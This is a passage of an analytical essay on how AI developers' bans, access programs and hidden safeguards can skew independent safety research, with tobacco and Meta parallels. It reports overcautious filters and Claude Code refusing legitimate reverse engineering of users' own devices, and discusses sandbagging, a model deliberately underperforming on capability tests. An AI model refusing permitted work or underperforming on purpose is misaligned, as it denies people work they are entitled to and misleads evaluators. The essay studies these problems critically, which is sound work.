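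The comparison covers companies' stated practices, which may differ from how they treated people. Longpre and colleagues credit Midjourney with an appeals process, for instance, but they also cite Midjourney user Reid Southen's experience as an example of researchers losing accounts with no opportunity to appeal. Meta's position differed from that of the other companies because it could withdraw a researcher's legal right to use its open-weight Llama 2 but not the downloaded copy.

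Anthropic now accepts appeals, and since June 2026 it has committed to giving a reason when it refuses a flagged API request. OpenAI's recent notices name the category of offense, but the user still has to guess which requests led to the notice. When OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" in October 2026, the researcher's public reply began, "Banned for reverse engineering work?"

Longpre and colleagues also observed that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, which let many red teamers test its models undisturbed. But if most testers break a rule that the company rarely enforces, it can choose which of them to punish and always have a valid ground.

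### Midjourney and Reid Southen

The case that most resembles retaliation involves Midjourney, which sells an image generator. Southen, an artist, tested it for copied images. In January 2024, he and Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, published the evidence in *IEEE Spectrum*, arguing that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". According to Longpre and colleagues, this work led Midjourney to suspend Southen's account repeatedly, without warning or justification. Midjourney gave no refunds, and such suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars.

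Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had also suspended accounts during public-interest research, but they say Midjourney did so most often. They withheld the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't check whether Southen's experience was typical.

Midjourney had a motive for retaliation, because evidence that its product reproduces copyrighted pictures could help artists and film studios sue it. It also changed its terms of service to threaten people who knowingly infringe copyright and cost it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues regard this as an attempt to deter research into copying. The clause could easily apply to Southen as well as to the pirates it appears to target, because the only way to prove that a model will copy a picture is to make it produce the copy.

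Southen is one of Longpre's co-authors, so the paper is partly his own account of the dispute, and it gives no dates for the suspensions. A routine copyright rule could explain the account's closure if Midjourney acted while Southen was still generating copies, but an innocent explanation would be less plausible if it acted only after he had published his results. The repeated suspensions don't necessarily show that Midjourney was targeting his research, since many companies automatically remove a banned user who returns under a new account.

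Retaliation is a plausible explanation, perhaps the most likely one. But Longpre and colleagues cite no internal message that would confirm it, and they don't compare Southen's treatment with that of customers who made similar pictures without writing about them.

### The reverse-engineering bans

OpenAI banned a security researcher by mistake in October 2026, though the ban looked suspicious at first. The researcher, who posts under the name log4j, had been reverse engineering a 2025 Samsung television, or taking its software apart to work out what it does. On October 23, two days after log4j published some of this work, OpenAI closed the account for "Cyber Abuse", and log4j lost about $500 with it. The researcher said the work involved only devices log4j owned and never included using OpenAI's products to hunt for vulnerabilities or write attack code.

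Koebler (2026), in *Reverse Engineer Anything*, a report for the news site 404 Media, collected similar complaints from people who were using AI to reverse-engineer their own devices. Claude Code had refused to continue, while OpenAI had warned some Codex users and restricted or closed the accounts of others. Koebler argued that large AI companies were protecting other large companies from customers who wanted control over the devices they had bought.

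The evidence better supports an overcautious filter. On October 26, two weeks before Koebler's report, the OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni wrote that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex. KIberblick likewise found no official ban at either company, only classifiers that react to the analysis of compiled software. Matt Brown, a security researcher, said every block he had seen fell into the "cyber" category, and he attributed the blocks to pressure on AI companies not to help criminals. Koebler also mentioned the recent closure of Decomp.wtf, a project that made it easier to take software apart. But VPNLab reports that the project's author closed it because other hobbyists objected, and that no AI company had applied pressure.

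On November 3, eleven days after the ban, log4j posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, apologized and restored access. 凤凰网's report of the email relies on that screenshot. OpenAI's apology makes deliberate suppression very unlikely, and log4j had been examining Samsung's product, not OpenAI's. The case also shows the risk of inferring motive from timing. A ban two days after publication looks like punishment, and without the email people might still be citing it as such.

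The way OpenAI corrected the mistake is less reassuring. By the time it wrote to log4j, the ban had caused a public row, and Eric S. Raymond, a prominent open-source programmer, had attacked AI companies' safety policies. It isn't clear whether an ordinary appeal would have worked as well for a doctoral student with no following. Another user reported on October 12 that OpenAI had banned a four-year-old account after a similar experiment. As of November 10, OpenAI had not said how many accounts it had closed. Its email to log4j did not mention reverse engineering or any change of policy, so other researchers could not tell from it what they could safely do.

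Hobbyists and security researchers can take this kind of work elsewhere. Brown is buying hardware to run models himself because, he says, the big companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model". He used an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. He can switch models because he uses them as tools, but a researcher studying how Codex itself behaves has to use Codex.

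### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic placed hidden limits on Claude Fable 5's help with frontier AI development without closing any accounts. Nathan Lambert quoted the description of these limits from the model's system card (its safety document) in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in Interconnects on June 9, 2026, the day the model launched.

The limits applied to work such as building the software that trains large models across many chips, or designing those chips. Anthropic named three methods of weakening the answers. It could modify the prompt before the model processed it, apply a steering vector (a pattern of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behavior by training only a small number of parameters. When requests concerned hacking, biology or copying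 the model, Anthropic instead passed them to Opus 4.8 and told the user.

According to the original card, quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic expected to affect 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect on those few organizations could be large even though the average was small. If each sent an average amount of traffic, around 30% of their requests would have been affected. Companies that build AI models probably send far more than the average, which would make the share smaller, but nearly all the requests from a university group studying how well Fable 5 does AI research might be affected.

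Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that critics worried the restrictions, and especially the secrecy, would stop academic researchers from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest. Lambert wrote that he could not trust the model in his own field, and asked why Anthropic had not sent these requests to a weaker model, as it did with biology. The next day Anthropic announced that it would do so. A June 11 changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change. Lambert welcomed it but thought that Anthropic had not fully repaired the damage to trust.

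Anthropic hid the limits for practical reasons, which it explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes time. It said it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few harmless requests affected. This is an advantage for someone who only wants help with programming. After the reversal, Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new classifiers.

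For someone measuring the model, a hidden limit is worse than a false alarm. It is also worse than a ban in one respect, because the researcher finishes the study and publishes a wrong number without realizing it, while a banned researcher knows the study is incomplete and can say so.

Suppose a researcher gives Fable 5 a set of 200 tasks in AI development, and without interference it would solve 60% of them. The hidden safeguard activates on half the tasks and cuts the success rate on those to 20%, so the researcher records an overall score of 40%. If the previous model scored 45%, the researcher will report that Fable 5 is worse at this work, when it is much better. Testing 20,000 similar tasks would only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong figure. Another laboratory that repeats the study through an ordinary account will get the same result and appear to confirm it.

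If the limit were visible, the researcher would see that another model had answered 100 of the tasks. The researcher could then report a score for the other 100 and state that the study had no result for the tasks the other model answered.

The error would also have favored Anthropic on a question that matters for safety. In the system card, Anthropic judged that the underlying model was well below the level of its human engineers at AI research and development. An outsider checking that judgment with an ordinary Fable 5 account would have got scores that were too low, and so would have been too ready to agree. The outsider might even have suspected the model of "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities, which safety researchers look for, because the hidden safeguard could have produced similar results.

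Anthropic disclosed the policy in advance, so a researcher who had read page 13 of the system card would have known that some scores might be unreliable, but could not have told which ones. The obvious check was to run the same tasks on Mythos 5, which has the same weights without some of the safeguards, but only a small number of vetted partners could use it.

No published study is known to have reached wrong results because of the hidden limits, and Anthropic abandoned them so quickly that few could have. Nothing suggests that it wanted to mislead evaluators. But the episode shows that a developer can selectively weaken a model's answers on a chosen subject. People objected within hours because Anthropic had disclosed the policy in writing. If it had said nothing, they might have taken much longer to notice, or not noticed at all.

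A safeguard's mistakes are easier to correct when users can see them. The day after the launch, Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and set off the biology safeguard. The reporter could see that a weaker model had taken over, and soon afterwards the same question got a normal answer. Researchers still have to watch for the switch, especially in Claude Code, where one flagged request can move the rest of a session to Opus 4.8. Someone who runs a long test overnight without recording which model gave each answer could attribute Opus 4.8's results to Fable.

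## How choosing researchers can bias the findings

A developer can make its model look better in published research than it should, without altering any study, by approving some kinds of researchers more often than others. This selection effect works because honest researchers differ in how likely they are to find a given problem.

Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe advice about medicines, mostly late in long conversations, and 100 researchers apply to test it. Forty plan to hold long conversations, and each has a 60% chance of finding the flaw. The other 60 plan to send single questions, and each has a 20% chance. Both methods are respectable, but single questions are cheaper and easier for other laboratories to repeat.

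If the developer approves everyone, or chooses researchers at random, about 36% of the studies will report the flaw (40% × 60% plus 60% × 20%). If it instead approves only 20% of the researchers who hold long conversations but 80% of those who send single questions, there will be 8 long-conversation studies, of which 4.8 find the flaw on average, and 48 single-question studies, of which 9.6 find it. That makes 14.4 of 56 studies, or about 26%.

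Nobody has falsified anything, and all 56 papers might deserve to pass peer review. The developer could truthfully announce that almost three-quarters of outside studies found no problem.

Filtering alone could produce this result. Long conversations use more credits and can look more like attempts to break the model's safeguards, so a reviewer who cared only about cost and misuse might reject the same people.

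A reader who sees only the 56 approved projects cannot tell whether the developer favored one method, because the developer would have approved the same mix if it had treated all researchers alike and only 10 had proposed using long conversations.

| | Developer favors single questions | Developer treats both methods alike |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants planning long conversations | 40 | 10 |
| Approved | 8 (20%) | 8 (80%) |
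| Applicants planning single questions | 60 | 60 |
| Approved | 48 (80%) | 48 (80%) |
| Studies that find the flaw, on average | 14.4 of 56 | 14.4 of 56 |

The difference between the two developers is in their refusals. The developer that favors single questions has turned away 32 researchers who wanted to hold long conversations, while the even-handed developer has turned away two. An outsider therefore needs to know who was refused and what they proposed. A public register could record this.

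Even a full list of refusals would need interpreting, because 36% reflects only the methods that applicants preferred and isn't the correct answer either. Ideally, every study would find the flaw if it is real. But if the long-conversation researchers were mistaking harmless advice for dangerous advice, refusing them would have made the published record more accurate.

The approved studies do contain a clue, since 60% of the long-conversation studies found the flaw and only 20% of the others did. But eight studies are weak evidence, and readers would have no such clue if the researchers differed in something that a paper doesn't report, such as persistence or a good sense of where to look.

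### Holman and Bruner's model

The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner showed how such a bias can build up over time in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). Their historical example was anti-arrhythmics, drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Researchers who counted irregular heartbeats tended to find that the drugs worked. Counting deaths was a harder test, and in 1989 a large trial found that two of the drugs made patients more likely to die. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, recount that drug companies funded and promoted only scientists whose methods tended to show the drugs as safe and effective. The funding made many of those scientists prominent in the field.

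Holman and Bruner simulated this by adapting an earlier model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. In Zollman's version, a community of scientists tries to find the better of two treatments. In each round, every scientist tests the treatment that seems better so far, shares the result with their neighbors in a network, and revises their estimates using the new data.

In Holman and Bruner's version of the model, scientists use different methods, some of which tend to make a company's product look better than it is. The company funds the scientists whose methods favor its product. Funded scientists can run more experiments, so they supply more of the data everyone else learns from. Science in the model also rewards merit, so productive scientists gain influence and their methods spread. The community can end up preferring the worse treatment even though every scientist reports real results and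 uses the method they would have chosen without the funding.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly this bias can compound. Suppose ten scientists use a method that favors a company's product, ten use one that does not, and each publishes one study a year. If the company triples the output of the first ten, they will publish 30 of the year's 40 studies, or 75%. If the next 20 scientists choose their methods in proportion to what they have read, 15 will use the favorable method. If the company triples their output too, they will publish 45 of 50 studies, or 90%.

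*Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) argues that this bias can emerge without corrupting any individual scientist if the community is epistemically diverse, meaning its members approach the question in different ways. If all the scientists used the same method, a company would have nothing to select. This is awkward because philosophers of science have often recommended diversity as a protection against bias.

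The model also weakens the case for conflict-of-interest statements and ethics training. Both rest partly on the idea that industry money biases science by corrupting researchers, and the Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* presents the model as a counterexample. A scientist who has never distorted a result has nothing to correct after an ethics course. Disclosure could still help readers notice that one company had funded most of the favorable studies, but it wouldn't produce the missing unfavorable ones.

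A simulation can show that a bias is possible, but not how common or large it is. The company in the model also has to recognize which methods favor it. That may not be hard, since a company could get much the same effect without understanding the methods by renewing the grants that produced favorable results.

The model is also about money, and access works differently. A scientist without a company grant can still study a drug, perhaps slowly and with public funding, but one who needs a developer's internal records and can't get them can't do the study at all. Selection by access can therefore skew the findings immediately, before it affects anyone's career.

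### The tobacco industry's research center

The Center for Indoor Air Research offers an unusually direct test of how project selection affects findings, because it chose projects in two ways. Three American tobacco companies created the center in 1988 to fund research on indoor air, including secondhand smoke. A board of scientists reviewed some proposals, while tobacco executives awarded the "special-reviewed" projects directly. Barnes and Bero (1996) compared the two sets of projects in *Industry-funded research and conflict of interest*.

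From 1989 to 1993 the center awarded about $11.2 million to peer-reviewed projects and $4.0 million to projects the executives chose. Lisa Bero later broke down this funding in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*. Seventy percent of the peer-reviewed projects studied indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke, while almost two-thirds of the executives' projects studied secondhand smoke. The executives' projects were also more likely to support the industry's position, and the industry was more likely to use them to argue against smoking restrictions.

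Most of the executives' projects measured how much smoke people were exposed to, not how it affected their health. A researcher might measure the air in a well-ventilated office and correctly report low levels of smoke. The industry could then cite the result to argue that secondhand smoke was harmless, even though such a study could not have detected lung cancer. Six researchers funded by the center testified at government hearings, and all of their statements supported the industry.

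The comparison is close to the one an outsider would want to make at an AI developer, but part of the difference in conclusions must come from the difference in topics, since a study of some other pollutant could hardly support or contradict the industry's position on smoke. Some of the center's research was also dishonest. A congressional subcommittee found that researchers had altered and fabricated data in one study, which had concluded that good ventilation could keep the air clean despite moderate smoking. In an earlier study by the same organization, the industry's trade association had picked the sites where researchers measured the smoke. The center is therefore good evidence that a company's choice of projects changes what gets studied and how useful the results are to the company, but it doesn't show that selection produced the whole difference.

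Peer review did not make the center neutral. In 1992 it removed secondhand smoke from its mission statement, and its research moved away from the health effects of smoke. Barnes and Bero suspected that the industry paid for the peer-reviewed work to gain credibility and draw attention to other pollutants. The scientists on the board may have chosen the best proposals they received, but the companies had decided the center's purpose.

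Researchers funded in this way may sincerely report that nobody influenced them. Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996) interviewed scientists who had taken money from the Council for Tobacco Research, an older and larger industry body, and from smaller related bodies. They generally said they felt no influence from the industry. Inder Verma, a gene-therapy researcher, had applied for funding because he respected the scientists on the council's board. A former board member said the companies had never put undue pressure on him in ten years.

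There is no reason to think they were lying, but their experience doesn't rule out that the council was selective about whom it funded. Most of its grants went to basic biology with little obvious connection to the effects of smoking, so the companies had little reason to interfere. When Gary Friedman used council money to show that smokers had more heart disease than nonsmokers, the council let him publish but, unusually, issued a press release that played down his result.

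Barnes and Bero later examined 106 review articles on secondhand smoke. Only the author's affiliation with the tobacco industry predicted whether a review would conclude that the smoke was harmless. The review's quality and whether it was peer reviewed made no difference. This is strong evidence of an association, though the industry may have picked authors who already agreed with it, influenced the authors it picked, or both.

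### Meta's 2020 election studies

Meta's studies of the 2020 US election are a closer parallel to AI because researchers needed access that the company controlled. Only Meta can change users' Facebook and Instagram feeds from inside the platforms, so other researchers cannot run the same experiments without it. In 2020 the company worked with 17 academics. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram Impact Democratic Processes*, the founders of Social Science One, which builds partnerships between companies and academics, recommended Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker to lead the academic side. Stroud and Tucker formed a team of researchers who already had ties to Social Science One.

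The academics set up strong safeguards. They took no money from Meta, although it paid for the study. They controlled the interpretation and framing of the papers, and an academic was always the lead author. The team registered its planned analyses in advance, which makes it harder to bury an unwelcome result. Meta executives were not supposed to see the first results until a few weeks before publication. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) described the academics as having "full operational and intellectual independence".

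Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent rapporteur. He watched 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews. In a 2023 article in Science, he called the research rigorous and trustworthy, but described it as "independence by permission" and advised against using the project as a model.

Wagner explained his judgment in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023). He said that choosing people already connected with Social Science One was efficient, but that one could argue Meta had "pre-vetted" them. However, some members of the team were longtime critics of Meta, so the company had not chosen only sympathetic researchers.

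Meta had more control over which questions the academics could ask. It let them switch some users to a chronological feed and pay others to leave the platform for a while, but it didn't let them invent new features that might reduce polarization. The academics never held the raw data on individual users. Meta also refused to give one team data on who follows whom. After Science accepted that team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used such data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had withheld something or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

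The order of publication also worked in Meta's favor. Its researchers recommended finishing the on-platform experiments first, and they had told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. The first four papers led to headlines suggesting that Facebook was not to blame for polarization. The order had an innocent reason, since the experiments were the quickest to analyze, and the academics agreed to it. Even so, someone who read only the early papers would have gotten a different picture than someone who waited for all 17.

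The academics could control their papers but not what Meta said about them. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, wrote that the four studies added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarization. The journal Science objected to Meta's interpretation, and Wagner said the journal was right.

### The dispute over the emergency changes

A more serious problem emerged after publication. In one of the four papers, Andrew Guess and colleagues compared Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one between September 24 and December 23, 2020. They found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. But the paper did not report that during the experiment Meta had introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures to limit the spread of false claims about the election.

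*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a different set of Meta's data to estimate the effect of the measures. Untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24% after the election. Because the measures changed the algorithmic feed, Guess's team may have compared the chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that contained unusually little news from untrustworthy sources.

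The correction could be large without reversing the result. The period from November 3 onward made up a little over half of the experiment. If the measures cut the share of untrustworthy content by 24% during that period, a rough calculation suggests that, without them, the algorithmic feed would have contained about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, compared with the 40.9% that Guess's team reported. This correction may be too large or too small because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledged that a surge in false claims around the election might have affected their estimate.

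Guess's team had warned in the original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Courthouse News reported that Science published the team's response and an editorial by its editor-in-chief alongside the criticism. Random assignment helps defend the experiment itself, since both groups used Facebook during the same weeks. But it doesn't justify applying the result to Facebook in an ordinary month, and readers who didn't know about the 63 changes couldn't judge how far to generalize.

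The argument continued with other members of the project. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* objected that academics who rely on a platform's own classifiers and categories produce findings that others cannot replicate, and that peer reviewers cannot assess this reliance unless the authors disclose it.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also criticized the project's statistics. In the experiment that paid people to leave Facebook, the researchers found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump. The result was statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.015), but not after they corrected for having tested many outcomes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's own researchers had used a much looser standard (p < 0.1) in a study of Facebook's benefits to well-being. The election researchers were right to correct for multiple tests, but if researchers apply a stricter standard to harms than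 to benefits, the published findings will be skewed toward benefits.

A newer paper from the same collaboration has similar limits. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation, discusses it in the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). For half of nearly 16,000 volunteers, the researchers removed posts from sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods. Exposure to those sources fell by about 70% in the targeted feeds, but none of the ten outcomes tracked on each platform, including belief in false claims, measurably changed.

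Rizoiu considers this good science, but the experiment took place during the same emergency measures. It counted a source as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it at least twice. Twelve of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees. Nobody can repeat the experiment in its original form in the United States, because Meta ended third-party fact-checking there in April 2025.

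The Meta project is weak evidence that a company picked researchers for their likely conclusions, but much better evidence that a company can shape the findings of capable, independent-minded researchers by controlling which questions they may ask and the conditions under which they collect data.

### Industry ties across a whole field

The most systematic recent evidence is *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), which examined 295 articles on social media in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Only 20% of the articles disclosed such a tie anywhere in the text. Kupferschmidt (2026) reported the missing disclosures in *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry*.

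Industry ties were concentrated among a few researchers, with the top 10% of authors having received 79% of the support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie. Holman and Bruner's model would predict roughly this pattern if companies backed particular scientists who then rose in the field. But companies might equally have sought out scientists who were already successful, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

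The study also found that researchers with industry ties were overrepresented in work on why people share misinformation and underrepresented in work on how the platforms themselves operate. This fits the worry that companies prefer research that puts responsibility on users. The finding is evidence of bias in which topics these researchers study, but the study did not test whether they reached more favorable conclusions than independent researchers working on the same question.

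### What carries over to AI

The biggest difference is that researchers who are refused credits can still pay for an ordinary account. If all 44 researchers refused in the invented example paid and ran their studies, the published record would contain all 100 studies, and the share reporting the flaw would return to 36%. If only half of the refused researchers using each method could afford to pay, the share would be about 32%. A credit program can therefore do little to bias the findings about a flaw that is cheap to test for.

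Even well-funded researchers need a company's cooperation to get usage data, examine a model's internals or talk to staff. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) warned that some studies may be possible only with a company's help, which companies give to "certain favoured academics". There are too few embedded evaluators for averages to mean much. If a developer admits four organizations and none of them examines how it responds to employees' safety concerns, there may be no outside findings on that subject, however honest and critical the four are. The tobacco center and the Meta studies both suggest that the subjects a company approves deserve as much attention as the conclusions its chosen researchers reach.

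Something similar to Meta's emergency measures can happen in AI research, because a developer can change a model's safeguards in the middle of a study. Anthropic's brief use of hidden limits in Fable 5 showed that such a change may not be obvious from the model's answers. Researchers can repeat a small, fixed set of test questions every day and look for sudden shifts. This would catch many changes made during the study, but not a limit that was in place from the start.

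No one has yet made a comparison like Barnes and Bero's for AI, because outsiders don't have the refused applications. Evaluators that developers choose do sometimes report inconvenient results, as METR did about the speed of Anthropic's progress. This is evidence against the crudest version of the worry, that companies admit only people who will praise them, but it reveals little about the researchers they turned away.

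Open-weight models can partly make up for the missing data. Researchers could train a known flaw into one and measure how often each testing method finds it. If the methods common in approved studies of closed models missed the flaw four times out of five, readers would know to treat a run of reassuring results with caution, even without seeing any refused access requests.

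## Fear of losing access and the research that is not done

Even a complete list of refused applications would leave out researchers who never applied and those who had an account but decided not to risk losing it. A chilling effect occurs when researchers drop a study, narrow it or withhold the results for fear of the consequences. This is harder to document than a ban, which leaves a record such as an email.

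### Weighing the risk of a ban

Whether a risky test is worth running depends on the chance of a ban, how much the researcher's other projects rely on the account, and what the researcher would gain by publishing. Suppose a doctoral student wants to study how readily a chatbot gives instructions for making poisons. The student values the paper at three months of other work, and losing the account would set other projects back by 12 months. The study is worth the risk if the student puts the chance of a ban below 25%, because a 25% chance of losing 12 months is an expected loss of three months.

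Developers probably ban far fewer than a quarter of the academics who run such tests, but the student has to guess. Suppose the developer tolerates this research and the true risk of a ban is 1%. Its usage policy still forbids the prompts, so the student thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. The student averages these to 25.5% and drops the study. The developer could reverse that decision by stating clearly what it tolerates.

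A much smaller fear is enough to change a study's subject. If the student could instead run a milder, risk-free study worth two and a half months, the risky one would be better by only half a month. A 5% chance of a ban, which means an average loss of 0.6 months, would then make the milder study the better choice. Chilling effects may therefore lead researchers to switch to safer studies more often than to cancel studies, and the safer studies are hard to distinguish from any other paper.

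The risk also adds up for people who test models for a living. If each study carries a 5% chance of a ban, someone who runs ten studies has about a 40% chance of at least one. A ban matters little to a hobbyist who doesn't need the account for anything else.

Invited evaluators have the most to lose, because nobody can buy their kind of access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few companies. These are good reasons to expect evaluators to be cautious, but METR's inconvenient findings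 about Anthropic suggest that an evaluator can resist the pressure.

What researchers think will get them banned also matters. Those who fear a filter that reacts to prompts will avoid certain tests, whatever the results would have been. Those who fear that the company will punish them for publishing may run the tests but report them only if the model does well. This second fear would do more to make the published findings too favorable.

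### What AI researchers have reported

Longpre and colleagues based their 2024 account of the chilling effect on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues. They reported that many researchers wait to see what happens to the first people who try a kind of test, then go no further than those people did. Researchers might also choose milder subjects, such as text instead of more provocative images. Some who found a serious flaw told only close contacts or delayed publishing it because they didn't know what was acceptable.

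Longpre and colleagues also describe a strong impression from the conversations that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programs, while applicants without connections might hear nothing. They acknowledge that this may be partly because there were too few staff to read the backlog of applications.

Longpre et al. give no numbers for these themes, so a reader can't tell whether three researchers or thirty had delayed a finding. They call their own sample skewed because it consisted of people who had gone ahead with safety research. It left out anyone who had been frightened into giving up, which would make the problem look smaller than it was. But the sample could also overstate the problem, because Longpre et al. were arguing for a safe harbor, and colleagues who had had trouble with a company probably had more to say on the subject than those who hadn't.

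Later policy documents repeat the claim without adding much to it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) refers to the "suppressive effects" of companies' terms but cites earlier work for them. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* shares authors with the 2024 paper and restates its argument. The paper and these two documents are therefore not three independent pieces of evidence.

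*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) provides a little evidence on the other side. Researchers interviewed 22 people in eight countries who had created or reused collections of red-teaming prompts. Fifteen were PhD students, who might be expected to worry most about losing an account. The interviewers asked about challenges and limitations and sorted the answers under 47 detailed headings. None of the headings refers to account bans or legal risk, though "practical challenges" could include them. One participant did mention the cost of using APIs for large experiments.

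Fear of bans has no heading of its own, as it probably would if it dominated this kind of work. But the interviews were about how people build and judge their datasets, and the interviewers found participants through public datasets and papers, so they missed the same people as Longpre and colleagues did.

Security researchers have faced legal threats for much longer. *Above the Parapets*, a post on the disclose.io blog, describes a 2026 study by Sunoo Park and Daniel R. Thomas of how researchers experience legal risk. The post calls it the first qualitative study of the subject and says that the case against overly broad anti-hacking laws had previously rested on anecdotes. Disclose.io has an interest here, since the study names it as part of the solution. A qualitative study can explain how fear changes people's decisions, but it isn't designed to measure how many projects they abandon.

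No survey seems to have asked a broad sample of AI researchers which studies they dropped in the past year and why. Social media researchers have answered a similar question.

### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who were studying political advertising. About 16,000 volunteers had installed the team's browser extension, Ad Observer, which passed on the ads they saw. Facebook's public library of political ads didn't show how advertisers had targeted them. The researchers combined the library with the volunteers' data on a public website, the Ad Observatory. They also checked the library and concluded that Facebook caught about 90% of the political ads that advertisers had failed to declare, which still left hundreds of thousands out.

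Clark (2021), writing for Facebook in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, said the company was protecting its users because the extension evaded its detection systems and collected data about people who had never installed it. By Clark's account, Facebook was patient while the researchers knowingly broke its terms for a year. It objected in the summer of 2020, and in October it sent a formal letter giving the team 45 days to stop. It later offered the researchers data on targeting in the 2020 election, which it described as more comprehensive than their own, but they declined.

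Laura Edelson, who led the research, disputed the privacy claim in an interview for The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021). As she understood it, the supposedly private data came from advertisers' pages, which are public. She also said the extension was still running. Facebook had instead closed the personal accounts her team used to reach the ad library and CrowdTangle, another Facebook research tool. This took down the Ad Observatory and a private tool that civil society groups used to look for misinformation and hate. In a statement quoted in The Independent's *Facebook shuts down accounts of researchers studying political ads on platform*, Edelson said more than two dozen other researchers and journalists had effectively lost access too.

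Clark had written that Facebook acted in line with its privacy program under an order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He added that he hoped Facebook was not using privacy as a pretext.

Facebook's terms prohibited scraping, or collecting data automatically, and closing accounts is an ordinary penalty for breaking them. But closing the researchers' accounts was an odd way to protect privacy, since it stopped research that Facebook had permitted and didn't affect the disputed extension. Edelson thought Facebook had singled out her team for publishing data on how advertisers targeted political ads, and she acknowledged that the company had a rational economic interest in controlling such information. That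 motive is plausible, though nobody has produced an internal message that confirms it.

Whatever Facebook's motive, other researchers could see that a dispute over one tool had ended a group's other work on the platform, along with the work of people who relied on the group. At least one other team gave up a study around this time. Digiday's *Princeton researchers ditch Facebook political ad project* reported that the team did so after Facebook used the same FTC defense.

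### X's lawsuit and the survey of researchers

On July 31, 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and had published reports critical of the platform. One report, from February 2023, estimated that ten banned accounts reinstated by Elon Musk would bring in up to $19 million a year in advertising revenue. X alleged that CCDH had scraped posts in breach of the terms of service and had used another organization's login to access data held by Brandwatch, a company that analyzes social media. X said the reports had cost it at least tens of millions of dollars in advertising.

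The federal judge who dismissed X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) did not accept that it was about data security. "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," he wrote in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (Breyer, 2024). X appealed, arguing that its claims concerned unlawful access and scraping, and that CCDH was an activist group trying to damage its business, according to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. X has a point about its terms, because they expressly banned scraping without consent and CCDH's own report named the scraping tool it had used. But X also wanted CCDH to pay for the loss of advertisers who left after reading the reports, and that loss came from publication.

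The appeals court heard the case on September 30, 2026. The judges appeared skeptical of X's claims, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. In early December, *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, a case page by the Knight Institute, which filed briefs against X's contract claim, still listed the case as awaiting a decision. CCDH has spent more than three years as a defendant despite winning in the lower court. That prospect might frighten a university researcher with no legal budget, even one with a very strong defense.

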